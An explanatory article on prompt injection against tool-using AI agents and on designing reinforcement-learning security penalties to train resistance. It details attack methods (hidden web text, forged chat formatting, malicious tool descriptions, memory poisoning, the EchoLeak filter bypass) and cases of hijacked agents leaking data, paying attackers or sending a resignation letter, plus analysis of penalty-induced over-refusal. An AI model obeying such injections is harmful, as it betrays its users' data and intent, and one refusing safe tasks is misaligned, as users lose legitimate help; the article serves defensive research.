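# Security penalties in reinforcement learning for tool-using agents

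## Agents, prompt injection and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a program that continues text using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. When engineers connect it to tools such as an email client, a file system or a web browser, it becomes an agent, which works in steps, calling tools and reading their results until it has finished a task. Agents already manage email, query databases and call outside services for their users, but they can also do harm. Someone can plant instructions in a document or message that the agent will read, and the agent may carry them out. An agent can also exceed its instructions without being attacked, for instance by deleting files in a folder that the user only asked it to inspect. In both cases the agent takes an unauthorised action, meaning a tool call that serves no goal the user or operator has approved.

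Developers try to train such behaviour out with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. They place attacks in the training tasks and make the score depend on whether the agent takes an unauthorised action. A security penalty is any part of the score that is lower when the agent takes such an action.

### The agent loop

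An agent starts with a system prompt and a user task. The system prompt comes from the developer or operator and sets out the agent's role, its rules and the tools it may use. The user task is the user's request. From these the model produces an action, which consists of some reasoning or a reply in words, usually along with one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as sending an email or editing a file. Ordinary software runs the function and appends the result to the text, and the model then processes the whole text again to produce its next action. The loop stops at the first action that contains no tool call, which is normally the agent's answer to the user.

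He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to turn discovered attacks into better defences, put this in symbols. Slightly simplified, the agent's context at step t is

Hₜ = (s, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

where s is the system prompt, u the user task, the a's are the agent's earlier actions and the o's are the tool results, or observations. The agent samples its next action from a probability distribution that depends on Hₜ. Because it samples, the same agent can handle the same inbox correctly on Monday and disastrously on Tuesday. Only s and u come from people the agent is supposed to obey. The observations come from outside, and once one of them carries an attacker's instruction, every later context carries it too.

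OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the key points of their unread email. In one of the unread messages, an attacker tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an address the attacker controls. Suppose there are twelve unread messages. The agent's first action is a tool call that returns the text of all twelve, including the attacker's. An agent that ignores the attacker's instruction writes the summary as its second action, and the loop ends. A hijacked agent instead searches the mailbox for tax documents, and its third action forwards them to the attacker. Summarising the email is the user task, and forwarding the documents is the injection task, which the attacker wants the agent to do instead of the user task or as well as it.

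### One stream of text

A language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) states that every token in the context passes through the same attention mechanism (the computation that relates tokens to one another), with no built-in distinction between an instruction to execute and data to read. The model therefore has much less to go on than a human assistant, who would see at once that the request came from the boss and the odd message from a stranger.

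The only separation between sources of text comes from role tags, which label each stretch of text as system prompt, user message, the model's own reasoning or tool result. The provider's software inserts the tags, and an attacker controls only the wording of the text inside them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far models rely on the tags. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different tags so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to text written in the style of a user but placed inside tool-result tags, and the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked in 2% of the cases where this confusion was weakest and in 70% of those where it was strongest.

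The second result is a correlation, and a classifier's reading of a model's activations is indirect evidence. But the result fits a distinction that is important for training. An agent might leave the tax documents alone because it recognises the email as a tool result, whose commands it should ignore however they are phrased, or because a request to forward tax documents resembles attacks seen in training. The agent's behaviour looks the same in both cases until an attacker tries an unfamiliar approach, when the second kind of resistance can fail. Ye and colleagues think that current defences depend largely on the second kind.

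### Injection and jailbreak

The attack in the email example is an indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in data the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. People often discuss it together with jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model into something its rules forbid. The model should respond to the two differently. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful, so a flat refusal is enough and deprives no one of legitimate help.

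In a prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong and still wants the summary. He and colleagues point out that the malicious text arrives alongside benign data that the agent has to read to finish the job. An agent that halts when it reaches the suspicious message keeps the tax documents safe but leaves eleven ordinary messages unsummarised. It also lets any stranger who has the user's address stop the agent with one alarming email. The agent should ignore the injected instruction and finish the summary, perhaps telling the user that something in the inbox looked wrong.

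Prompt injection can make an agent follow an attacker's instructions and also fail to complete the user's task. In a demonstration that OpenAI published, its automated attacker planted a message in a mailbox directing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the message while working on the request, sent the resignation, and never wrote the reply. OpenAI used the exploit to harden its browser agent further, but it expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

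### From ranked instructions to reinforcement learning

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took an older approach in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the ranking. The model became far more robust to attacks, including some kinds absent from its training, but it also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

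Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that a model will reproduce a fixed example of good behaviour. For the email agent, the example might be a recorded run in which it fetched and summarised the messages. The recording contains only good behaviour, so if the agent begins to search for tax documents, it has no example of what to do next, and the training provides no signal that the search is wrong.

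Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used it to teach GPT-5-Mini the same kind of ranking, with a second model writing new conflicting instructions during training. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. A model rewarded for protecting passwords can learn to refuse whenever a password appears, even when the user is entitled to see it. This is over-refusal, which means stopping or asking for confirmation when the task is safe and authorised. To discourage it, they included harmless requests in the training set and counted refusing them as failure.

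*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the basic parts of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. Its policy is the rule that maps the current temperature to an action, turning the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature fluctuates. Over many episodes, updates to the policy make the choices that led to more reward more likely, and the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

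For the email agent, the policy is the language model, whose weights determine how probable each next action is. An episode is called a rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task, including all the reasoning, tool calls and results. A grader, which may be a program, a classifier or another model, decides whether the agent completed its task or broke a security rule. That decision determines the reward, and the update adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more probable. Unlike the thermostat, the model starts out highly capable, and as Lambert explains, developers usually add a term that keeps it close to its starting point so that training for reward does not ruin its other abilities.

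### Scoring rollouts against each other

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself. On an easy task every attempt earns it. What the update needs is some idea of whether an attempt was better or worse than this agent usually manages on this task. An older algorithm, PPO, obtains that from a second network, typically about as large as the model in training, which learns to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dispensed with the second network in work on mathematical reasoning. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and uses their average as the yardstick. For attempt i in a group with rewards r,

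Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group are spread. Aᵢ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone. The full objective also limits how much any one update can gain by changing the model's probabilities.

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of a group's rewards makes the rarer outcome in the group count for more. For example, a group might contain eight rollouts of the email task with the attacker's message in the inbox, where the reward is 1 if the agent delivers the summary and forwards nothing, and 0 otherwise. Early in training, perhaps two of the eight succeed. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about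 −0.58. Later, when seven of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of about +0.38 and the one failure about −2.65.

When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the agent learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Under such a reward, the agent therefore learns nothing from an injection that it always resists or one that always succeeds. Attacks are useful for training only if they sometimes work on the current agent, and the set of useful attacks changes as the agent improves.

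The signal also doesn't separate good steps from bad ones, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage when the grader scores only the final outcome. If the agent summarises eleven messages well and then forwards the tax documents, the update discourages both the summary and the forwarding. An agent that ignored the injection but stopped halfway through the summary would get the same 0 as one that sent the documents, as He and colleagues observe, although the two mistakes need different corrections.

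### Measuring security and usefulness

Most of the research uses measures from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack messaging account. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, such as properly summarizing a clean inbox. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the injection task, here forwarding the documents. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes with an injection present. Ordinary code determines these outcomes by inspecting the simulated environment after the run, for example to check whether an email was sent (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

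Researchers do not all count utility under attack in the same way, and the difference shows up when an agent serves both masters.

| What the agent does with the attacked inbox | Counts towards ASR | Counts towards utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary, forwards nothing | No | Yes |
| Writes the summary and forwards the documents | Yes | Yes for He and colleagues; no for Debenedetti and colleagues |
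| Forwards the documents, writes no summary | Yes | No |
| Stops without doing either | No | No |

The last row is why an ASR should not be read alone. An agent that answers every request with an empty message never forwards a tax document, so its ASR is a perfect 0%, but its benign utility and utility under attack are also 0%. A second agent that summarises the inbox correctly in 90 of 100 attacked runs and forwards the documents in 5 has a worse ASR, but it is the only usable agent of the two.

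Real agents land in that last row for less obvious reasons, and some do so because they are incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024, since superseded, tended to be easier to attack. They suggested that this was because weaker models often fail at the attacker's task even after the injection has redirected them. AgentDojo offers a way to check for this by giving the agent the injection task as an ordinary user request and seeing whether it can complete it.

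Other agents become less useful when defended. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a test of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a frontier model, with and without a filter called PIGuard. Injections written in advance succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and 0.0% with it. However, the filter also reduced benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, so the agent completed over a third fewer tasks. Attacks that AutoDojo generated itself still succeeded against the filtered model in 8.2% of cases, more often than the prewritten injections had succeeded without the filter.

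## How injected instructions reach an agent

An injection can do nothing until it enters the agent's context. OpenAI says its browser agent may encounter hostile text in emails and their attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and ordinary web pages. The damage an injection can do depends on the agent's tools. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this in terms of sources and sinks, which are terms from software security. A source is any way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. An attacker needs both, so an agent that reads the whole web but can only write summaries is a poor target.

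### Routes into the context

Web pages and emails are the easiest routes because anyone can publish or send them. On a web page, the attacker can hide text from human visitors by shrinking it to nothing, matching it to the background colour or positioning it off the screen. Software that extracts the page's text for a model often picks it up anyway. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, documents 22 techniques for hiding and wording injections. One scam page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it, only one of which had to get past the filters. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a reviewing system in actual use.

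Shared documents and code repositories are full of legitimate instructions, which helps an attacker hide malicious ones. A project's setup notes list commands for the reader to run, and a coding agent can often run them. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website that posed as the download page of a Python library. Human visitors saw a request to buy a developer key, while a hidden block of text gave AI agents step-by-step instructions, including code, for paying in cryptocurrency. Zscaler, the security company that found the site, traced it to a GitHub account and found ten repositories tied to similar sites.

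Injected instructions reach an agent through tool results, such as emails, web pages, database records and API replies. An attacker can place them there without breaking into the service that supplies the results, because strangers can write product reviews and support tickets that the agent may later read through a tool its user trusts.

An agent also reads the names and descriptions of its tools to decide which one to call. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang et al., 2026) presents an attack that exploits this, in which the attacker publishes a malicious tool in a public directory and waits for someone to install it. The tool's code can see only the arguments that the agent passes to it, not the current conversation. The attacker therefore writes the description to make the agent choose the tool and copy the user's request, the conversation history or the list of installed tools into the arguments,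 which the code then sends to the attacker. The description presents this information as something the tool needs to work correctly, and contains no open command.

Any of these routes can carry forged chat formatting, which is text that imitates the boundary between one message and the next. It is meant to make the model treat what follows as coming from the user or the developer. The attacker cannot insert real role tags, but the results of Ye and colleagues suggest that an imitation may be enough. Unit 42 found a related trick in the scam advertisement, where the attacker tried to close a block of structured data early and add a field recording that the advertisement had passed its review.

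### What attackers want the agent to do

OpenAI reports that the attacks it sees people develop against ChatGPT most often try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a third party. It says its safety training defeats most of those it knows about, but it gives no rate. Even a tool that only opens web addresses can let an agent leak a password, because the agent can include the password in an address on the attacker's server, which records every request.

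Other injections target payments and messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. One included a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and full instructions for completing the transaction. The amount requested through the fake Python library was only 0.0012 ETH, a few dollars at most, and Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose that amount to stay within agents' spending limits.

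Forcepoint also found an injection designed to make coding assistants delete files and directories through the command line. Agents sometimes delete files they shouldn't with no attacker involved, so deleted files alone are not proof of an injection.

An injection can also outlast the task. Many agents keep a memory of preferences and summaries from earlier sessions, and Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, include it in their description of how an agent chooses its next action:

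aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

This is the same agent loop with a memory Mₜ added. Here f is the language model, p is the user's request, and Trₜ₋₁ contains the actions and observations so far. A new task brings a new p and an empty Tr, but M carries over. Suppose an attacker gets the email agent to record in M a false preference for copying every invoice to a certain address. The agent may then leak invoices weeks later, while handling an inbox that contains nothing malicious.

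Poisoned memory complicates training because a rollout covers only one task. The hostile email that puts a false preference into memory and the leak that results occur in different rollouts. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026.

### How an injection persuades

Early injections were direct commands. An attacker could edit a Wikipedia article to include instructions for AI agents, and models with no training against such attacks often followed them. According to OpenAI, newer models are less vulnerable to this, and the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people.

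An injected instruction can claim that the user's task is finished. For example, if the user asked the agent to send a summary, an email can make it look as though the summary has already gone out, so that the attacker's request looks like the next task. Obeying the email then doesn't appear to conflict with serving the user.

Injected instructions can also pose as workflow metadata, meaning the status fields, validation results and required parameters that accompany routine work. The malicious tool description in *ContextLeak* does this, and so does the fake library, which presents a payment to the attacker as a licensing step. An agent has to heed such details to be useful, because genuine tools return errors that explain what to supply before trying again.

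Attackers also claim prior authorisation. In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI an email that read like a colleague's follow-up about a staff restructuring. Among some ordinary tasks was a claim that the recipient's assistant had full authority to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to what the email called a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process. OpenAI argues that a filter would have to detect a lie to catch such a message, often without the necessary context. Unlike the filter, the agent can use the claim's source to judge it. A stranger's email cannot grant authority over the user's data, however plausible it sounds, and an agent that has learned this does not need to work out whether the restructuring is real.

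Finally, an attacker can forge the format of a trusted message. Attackers can easily combine these strategies. For example, the hidden text in the scam advertisement claimed to replace the reviewer's system instructions with new ones, and also claimed that a compliance team had already validated the content.

### The resignation letter

OpenAI's automated attacker, a model trained to find injections, produced the resignation letter attack described earlier. The attack, which OpenAI published on 22 December 2025, uses no unusual steps.

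1. The attacker's email, with its instruction to resign, arrives in the user's inbox. Nothing happens yet.
2. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. That is the only goal anyone has authorised.
3. While working on it, the agent comes across the attacker's email. The text enters the context as an observation.
4. The agent treats the instructions as authoritative and sends the resignation.
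5. The agent never writes the out-of-office reply.

The attacker did not need to know what the user would ask or when, only that some task would eventually lead the agent to read the email. OpenAI sensibly advises users to give specific instructions, because a broad request to review the inbox and do whatever is needed leaves more room for manipulation, but the request here was already specific. OpenAI also designs its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential steps such as sending an email, which gives an attentive user a chance to stop the letter.

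### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies were already using to answer employees' questions from the organisation's email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025 that an outsider could make Copilot leak that material by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything, only to ask Copilot a question later. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June.

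*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injections, and the researchers got past it by sending an email whose instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. They also had to make Copilot retrieve the email, so they wrote many sections on different workplace topics, at least one of which was likely to match whatever the employee asked. The instructions directed Copilot to put the most sensitive information from its context into an image URL.

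Two more safeguards failed after that. Copilot's software removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser then tried to load the image automatically. Microsoft allowed images to load only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would pass the request on to the attacker's server.

Copilot could not send email itself, so it leaked the secret in its answer. A grader that checked only for forbidden tool calls would not have penalised the leak.

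*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes what it calls the first known case of prompt injection weaponised to extract data from a production AI system, although the only people known to have used the attack are the researchers who reported it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to the official record, CVE-2025-32711, as reproduced by GCVE (2025). In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025.

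### What the attacker can change, see and try

Siu and colleagues assume an attacker who works through the agent's inputs and does not tamper with the model's training or the agent's code. In an indirect injection, the user's request is genuine, but the attacker controls some of the agent's observations and, through them, perhaps its memory. The attacker may know which tools the agent has and may watch some of its actions, but typically cannot read other users' private data or the exact security policy.

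Whether an action is a breach depends on more than the action. Siu and colleagues judge it against an execution context:

Cₜ = (p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ, Eₜ, S_auth,t, G)

The first three terms are the request, the history and the memory. Eₜ is the state of outside systems such as files and mailboxes, S_auth,t is the set of authenticated sources (logged-in users and system processes), and G records which sources may access which others. An action is secure only if the agent is pursuing an authorised goal, the action serves that goal, the instruction comes from an authenticated source, and data flows only where G permits.

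An indirect prompt injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The resignation letter meets both conditions. If the user had typed the request to resign, the same letter to the chief executive would have been legitimate. Siu and colleagues criticise an older definition that counts any prompt inside data as an attack. A defence built on that definition would obstruct a user who asks the agent to work through a to-do list in a shared document.

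Applying their definition requires knowing which text in the context caused an action, and developers can't determine this just by inspecting the neural network. A developer who plants an injection in a training task at least knows where the hostile text is.

How much the attacker can practise also affects how hard the agent is to defend. In a static attack, the attacker writes the injection in advance and uses it unchanged, while in an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises it in response to what the target agent does. The sources make quite different assumptions about how much practice the attacker gets.

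| Attacker | Controls | Observes | Can query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sender in EchoLeak | Emails or documents sent to an employee | Only the data that leaks out | Not the victim's Copilot |
| Tool publisher in Jia and colleagues | The name, description and code of one tool | What their own copy of the agent does | Their own copy, repeatedly |
| OpenAI's automated attacker | Injections in content the agent reads | The target's full reasoning and actions | A simulation of the target, repeatedly |

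Jia and colleagues' attacker never sees the victim's request or conversation. The attacker installs the same agent, invents users with varied requests and histories, and keeps adjusting the tool description until it works on most of them. This is realistic for any agent sold to the public, so an attacker's inability to query a particular person's agent offers that person little protection. OpenAI gives its own attacker more information than outsiders get, including reasoning that it does not disclose to users, in the hope of finding exploits first.

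### Attacks in the wild

The injections that researchers have found on the public web are mostly crude. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most matches were harmless, and many were articles and research papers about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were aimed at stealing data, and several at deleting files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no count for it, so the rise may be from a small base.

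*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 12,075 injections on 9,676 Common Crawl pages, which belonged to only 285 hosts. Adding data from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected machines, raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Many were copies, as the full set contained only 363 distinct templates. Some site operators place injections on their own pages, and a single operator can account for many of them, so the number of hosts is a better measure of how common the practice is.

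Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares Google's results with Forcepoint's. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. By August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) was reporting that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

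Both companies searched for stock phrases, so they were more likely to find crude attacks. They could easily have missed a message like EchoLeak's, which never mentioned AI. They also searched only the public web, so their findings don't cover private email, the route used in both the resignation letter case and EchoLeak.

There is little evidence on how often agents obey injected instructions, which counts of injections do not measure. Zscaler tested the fake library's page on a sandboxed agent with browsing and payment tools, using each of 26 language models. Four made the payment: two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's real cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount that the page requested.

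## Putting security into the reward

The reward for a tool-using agent has to reflect both task completion and security in one number. Let U be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise. Let V be 1 if the rollout contains a security violation, such as forwarding the tax documents, and 0 otherwise. A grader supplies both values, and we assume for now that they are always correct.

The gated reward pays only for a completed task with no violation:

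R = U(1 − V)

The additive penalty subtracts a fixed amount for a violation:

R = U − λV

Here λ (lambda) is the number of completed tasks that one violation cancels, so with λ = 2 one leak cancels two summaries. In the constrained form, the developer sets a limit on the average of V instead of choosing λ. Training then maximises the average of U, adjusting λ along the way to keep the average of V below the limit.

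### One group under two rewards

The table shows an invented group of four rollouts of the email task, one for each combination of U and V, with λ = 2. The advantages follow the GRPO formula and use the population standard deviation.

| What the agent does | U | V | Gated reward | Advantage | Penalised reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary, forwards nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.34 |
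| Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Forwards the documents, writes no summary | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −2 | −1.34 |
| Writes the summary and forwards the documents | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.45 |

With the penalty, the refusal has an advantage of +0.45 because the two violations pull the group's average reward down to −0.5. GRPO reinforces rollouts that score above the average, so training on this group makes the agent more likely to refuse, even though the user asked for a summary and got none. With the gate, only the safe completion has a positive advantage. But the refusal has the same advantage (−0.58) as the rollout that sent the tax documents to a stranger, so the agent doesn't learn which is worse.

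How much the penalty favours refusal depends on the other rollouts in the group. If three rollouts had completed the task safely and the fourth had refused, the average would be 0.75 and the refusal's advantage would be −1.73 under either reward. The penalty raises refusal's advantage when violations are common, which is most likely early in training.

### Gated rewards in use

He et al. use the gated reward on attacked tasks and U alone on clean ones. With no other rewards, they tested this setup on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against injections that forge chat formatting, an attack type they had kept out of training. ASR fell from 46.19% to 3.57%, and utility under attack rose from 31.90% to 45.48%. Benign utility fell from 61.86% to 59.79%. It fell further on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, from 40.21% to 35.05%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same attacks reduced benign utility more for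 both models. He et al. suggest that the remaining loss may occur because the gate treats unfinished and hijacked rollouts the same way.

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar multiplied reward in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*. They multiplied formatting checks by a check that the agent had responded correctly to the threat, whether by acting, refusing or asking the user first. A malformed reply therefore earns 0, even if it is safe.

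In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI sets the same goal that the agent should ignore malicious instructions and solve its original task. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker model whose injections OpenAI added to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. In environments where the attacker writes a user or developer message directly, programmatic checks reward whichever succeeded, the agent or the attacker.

### Penalties in use

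Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, give each rollout +1 or −1 for safety and another +1 or −1 for usefulness, then add the two. Written with U and V, the total is

(1 − 2V) + (2U − 1) = 2(U − V)

This reward is twice the additive penalty with λ = 1, and GRPO cancels the factor of two when it divides by the standard deviation. A refusal scores 0, as does a rollout that does what both the user and the attacker want. In the four-rollout group, both would have an advantage of 0, so training would neither encourage nor discourage them. Wang and colleagues make an exception for entirely harmful requests, where a safe refusal also earns the usefulness point.

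*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assigns a reward of 1.0 for safe completion, −0.2 for a safe rollout that leaves the task unfinished, and −1.0 for any violation. Under the additive penalty, a hijacked agent can offset part of the penalty by also writing the summary. *CoER* prevents this by giving every violation the same reward, whether or not the agent finishes the task. Unlike the gate, it also gives refusal and hijacking different rewards.

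*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) scores individual steps of a rollout. A step receives 2 for identifying and refusing the injection, −0.5 if the verdict is unclear and −8 if the attack succeeds. It also receives 1.2 for advancing the user task, −0.15 for making no progress and −2.5 for wasting the step. Badly formatted actions lose 0.25 or 0.5. Yang and colleagues made the penalty for a successful attack much larger than the reward for refusing the injection to make the agent averse to risk.

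A security term can also cover an agent that oversteps when no attacker is present. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) bases a tool-calling agent's reward for each rollout on whether the agent tried every standard tool before its first risky one and whether it completed the task with standard tools alone.

### How large a penalty can be

Under the additive penalty, refusing always earns 0. Let p be the chance that an attempt completes the user task, and q the chance that it includes a violation. An attempt then earns, on average,

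p − λq

so attempting beats refusing only when

λ < p / q

Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, which makes the limit 3. With λ = 2, an attempt is worth 0.2 on average. With λ = 4, it is worth −0.2, so an agent that maximises its reward would refuse every task of this kind. In the four-rollout group, completions and violations were equally common, so the limit was 1. The refusal gained there because λ was 2, which is above that limit.

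λ can also be too small. A rollout that writes the summary and leaks the documents earns 1 − λ, which is better than refusing if λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, this rollout would have an advantage of +0.45 in the four-rollout group, so training would reinforce the leak along with the summary. A value between 1 and p/q avoids both problems, but none exists for an agent that commits violations at least as often as it completes tasks.

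The limit changes during training because q falls as the agent learns to resist. If q drops from 0.2 to 0.02 while p stays at 0.6, the limit rises from 3 to 30. A penalty that is harmless late in training can therefore teach the agent to refuse everything if applied at the start. The agent may then be stuck, because a group made up entirely of refusals has identical rewards and produces no update. Yang and colleagues begin with supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the agent declines the injection and continues with the user's task, which should lower q before any penalty applies.

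With the gated reward, an attempt earns on average s, the probability that it ends in a safe completion. This can't be negative, so attempting is never worse than refusing. Zhang and colleagues' tiers fall in between. With their numbers, attempting is worthwhile whenever q is less than 1.5s.

Yang and colleagues intend their progress score to stop the agent from abandoning tasks to stay safe, but the scores can still favor abandoning a task. Suppose the agent can spot the injection and stop, scoring 2 for safety and −2.5 for a wasted step, or −0.5 in total. If it continues, it scores 3.2 if it resists the injection and advances the task, or −10.5 if it obeys the attacker and wastes the step. On these raw scores, stopping is better on average once the chance of obeying exceeds about 27%.

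### Letting training adjust λ

To choose λ in advance, a developer has to guess p and q. *SafeDojo* (2026), a study of robot control, notes that fixed penalties also set no explicit safety boundary. Training can keep favouring high-reward behaviour that breaks the limit the developer had in mind.

The constrained form states that limit directly. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapted it to GRPO. If d is the highest acceptable share of rollouts with a violation, training looks for the agent that maximises

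E[U] − λ(E[V] − d)

where E[·] is an average over rollouts, while λ moves in the opposite direction, to minimise the same expression. In the standard method, λ changes after each batch in proportion to the excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V̄ − d))

V̄ is the share of rollouts in the batch that contain a violation, and η is a step size. Suppose d is 5%, λ is 1 and η is 2. If 20% of the rollouts in a batch contain violations, λ rises to 1.3. If only 1% do in a later batch, λ falls by 0.08. Developers and their security teams can discuss a 5% violation rate much more easily than a λ of 2.

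An agent that refuses everything meets any limit. But its average U is 0, so refusing everything is the best solution only when the agent has no useful way to stay under the limit. During training, λ can still rise above p/q and make the agent refuse until violations become rare and λ falls.

Girgis and colleagues tested their method on driving, mathematics and a small gridworld, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Researchers have applied the constrained form mainly to problems other than prompt injection. The closest to prompt injection is *HIPO* (2026), which trains a model to be as useful as possible to the user while keeping its average compliance with the system prompt above a threshold. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) applies constrained reinforcement learning to agents, but limits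 how often the agent's set of candidate answers misses the correct one. *CAPO* (2026) also gives each limit its own adjustable λ, but uses it to rewrite the agent's system prompt without changing the agent's weights.

A limit on the average also provides less security than it appears to, because the 5% applies only to the attacks used in training. An attacker who can try repeatedly will concentrate on whatever still works, so the rate in deployment could be far higher.

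*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which concerns chat models, argues against an adaptive λ. It says the usual guarantees hold only for an average over the successive models produced during training, and that developers cannot average a large model's weights across training. It proposes a suitably large fixed penalty that applies only while average violations exceed the limit. Unlike a plain additive penalty, this does not push the agent towards refusal once average violations are within the limit. It controls only the average, so any single reply may still be unsafe.

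An adaptive λ is also sensitive to grading errors. If the grader misses half of all violations, a true rate of 10% looks like 5%, and λ stops rising. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) found a version of this problem in vision-language models, where the scorer's bias, rather than the chosen limit, determined λ. The remedy was to label a few hundred training responses and use them to correct the scores.

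### Normalising before adding

*Safety as a Budget* also found that GRPO can make the size of λ irrelevant. Suppose that all four rollouts write the summary and one also leaks the documents. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − λ. The leaking rollout then has an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, whether λ is 0.01 or 100, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes the scale of the penalty. Raising λ during training therefore doesn't change the update in this case.

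In the original four-rollout group, λ does affect the advantages. As λ grows, they approach +1 for both the safe completion and the refusal, and −1 for the two violations. A very large penalty therefore removes the incentive to finish the task rather than refuse it.

Girgis and colleagues avoid the cancellation by standardising U and V separately within the group and applying λ afterwards. Slightly simplified, the advantage is

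Aᵢ = z(Uᵢ) − λz(Vᵢ)

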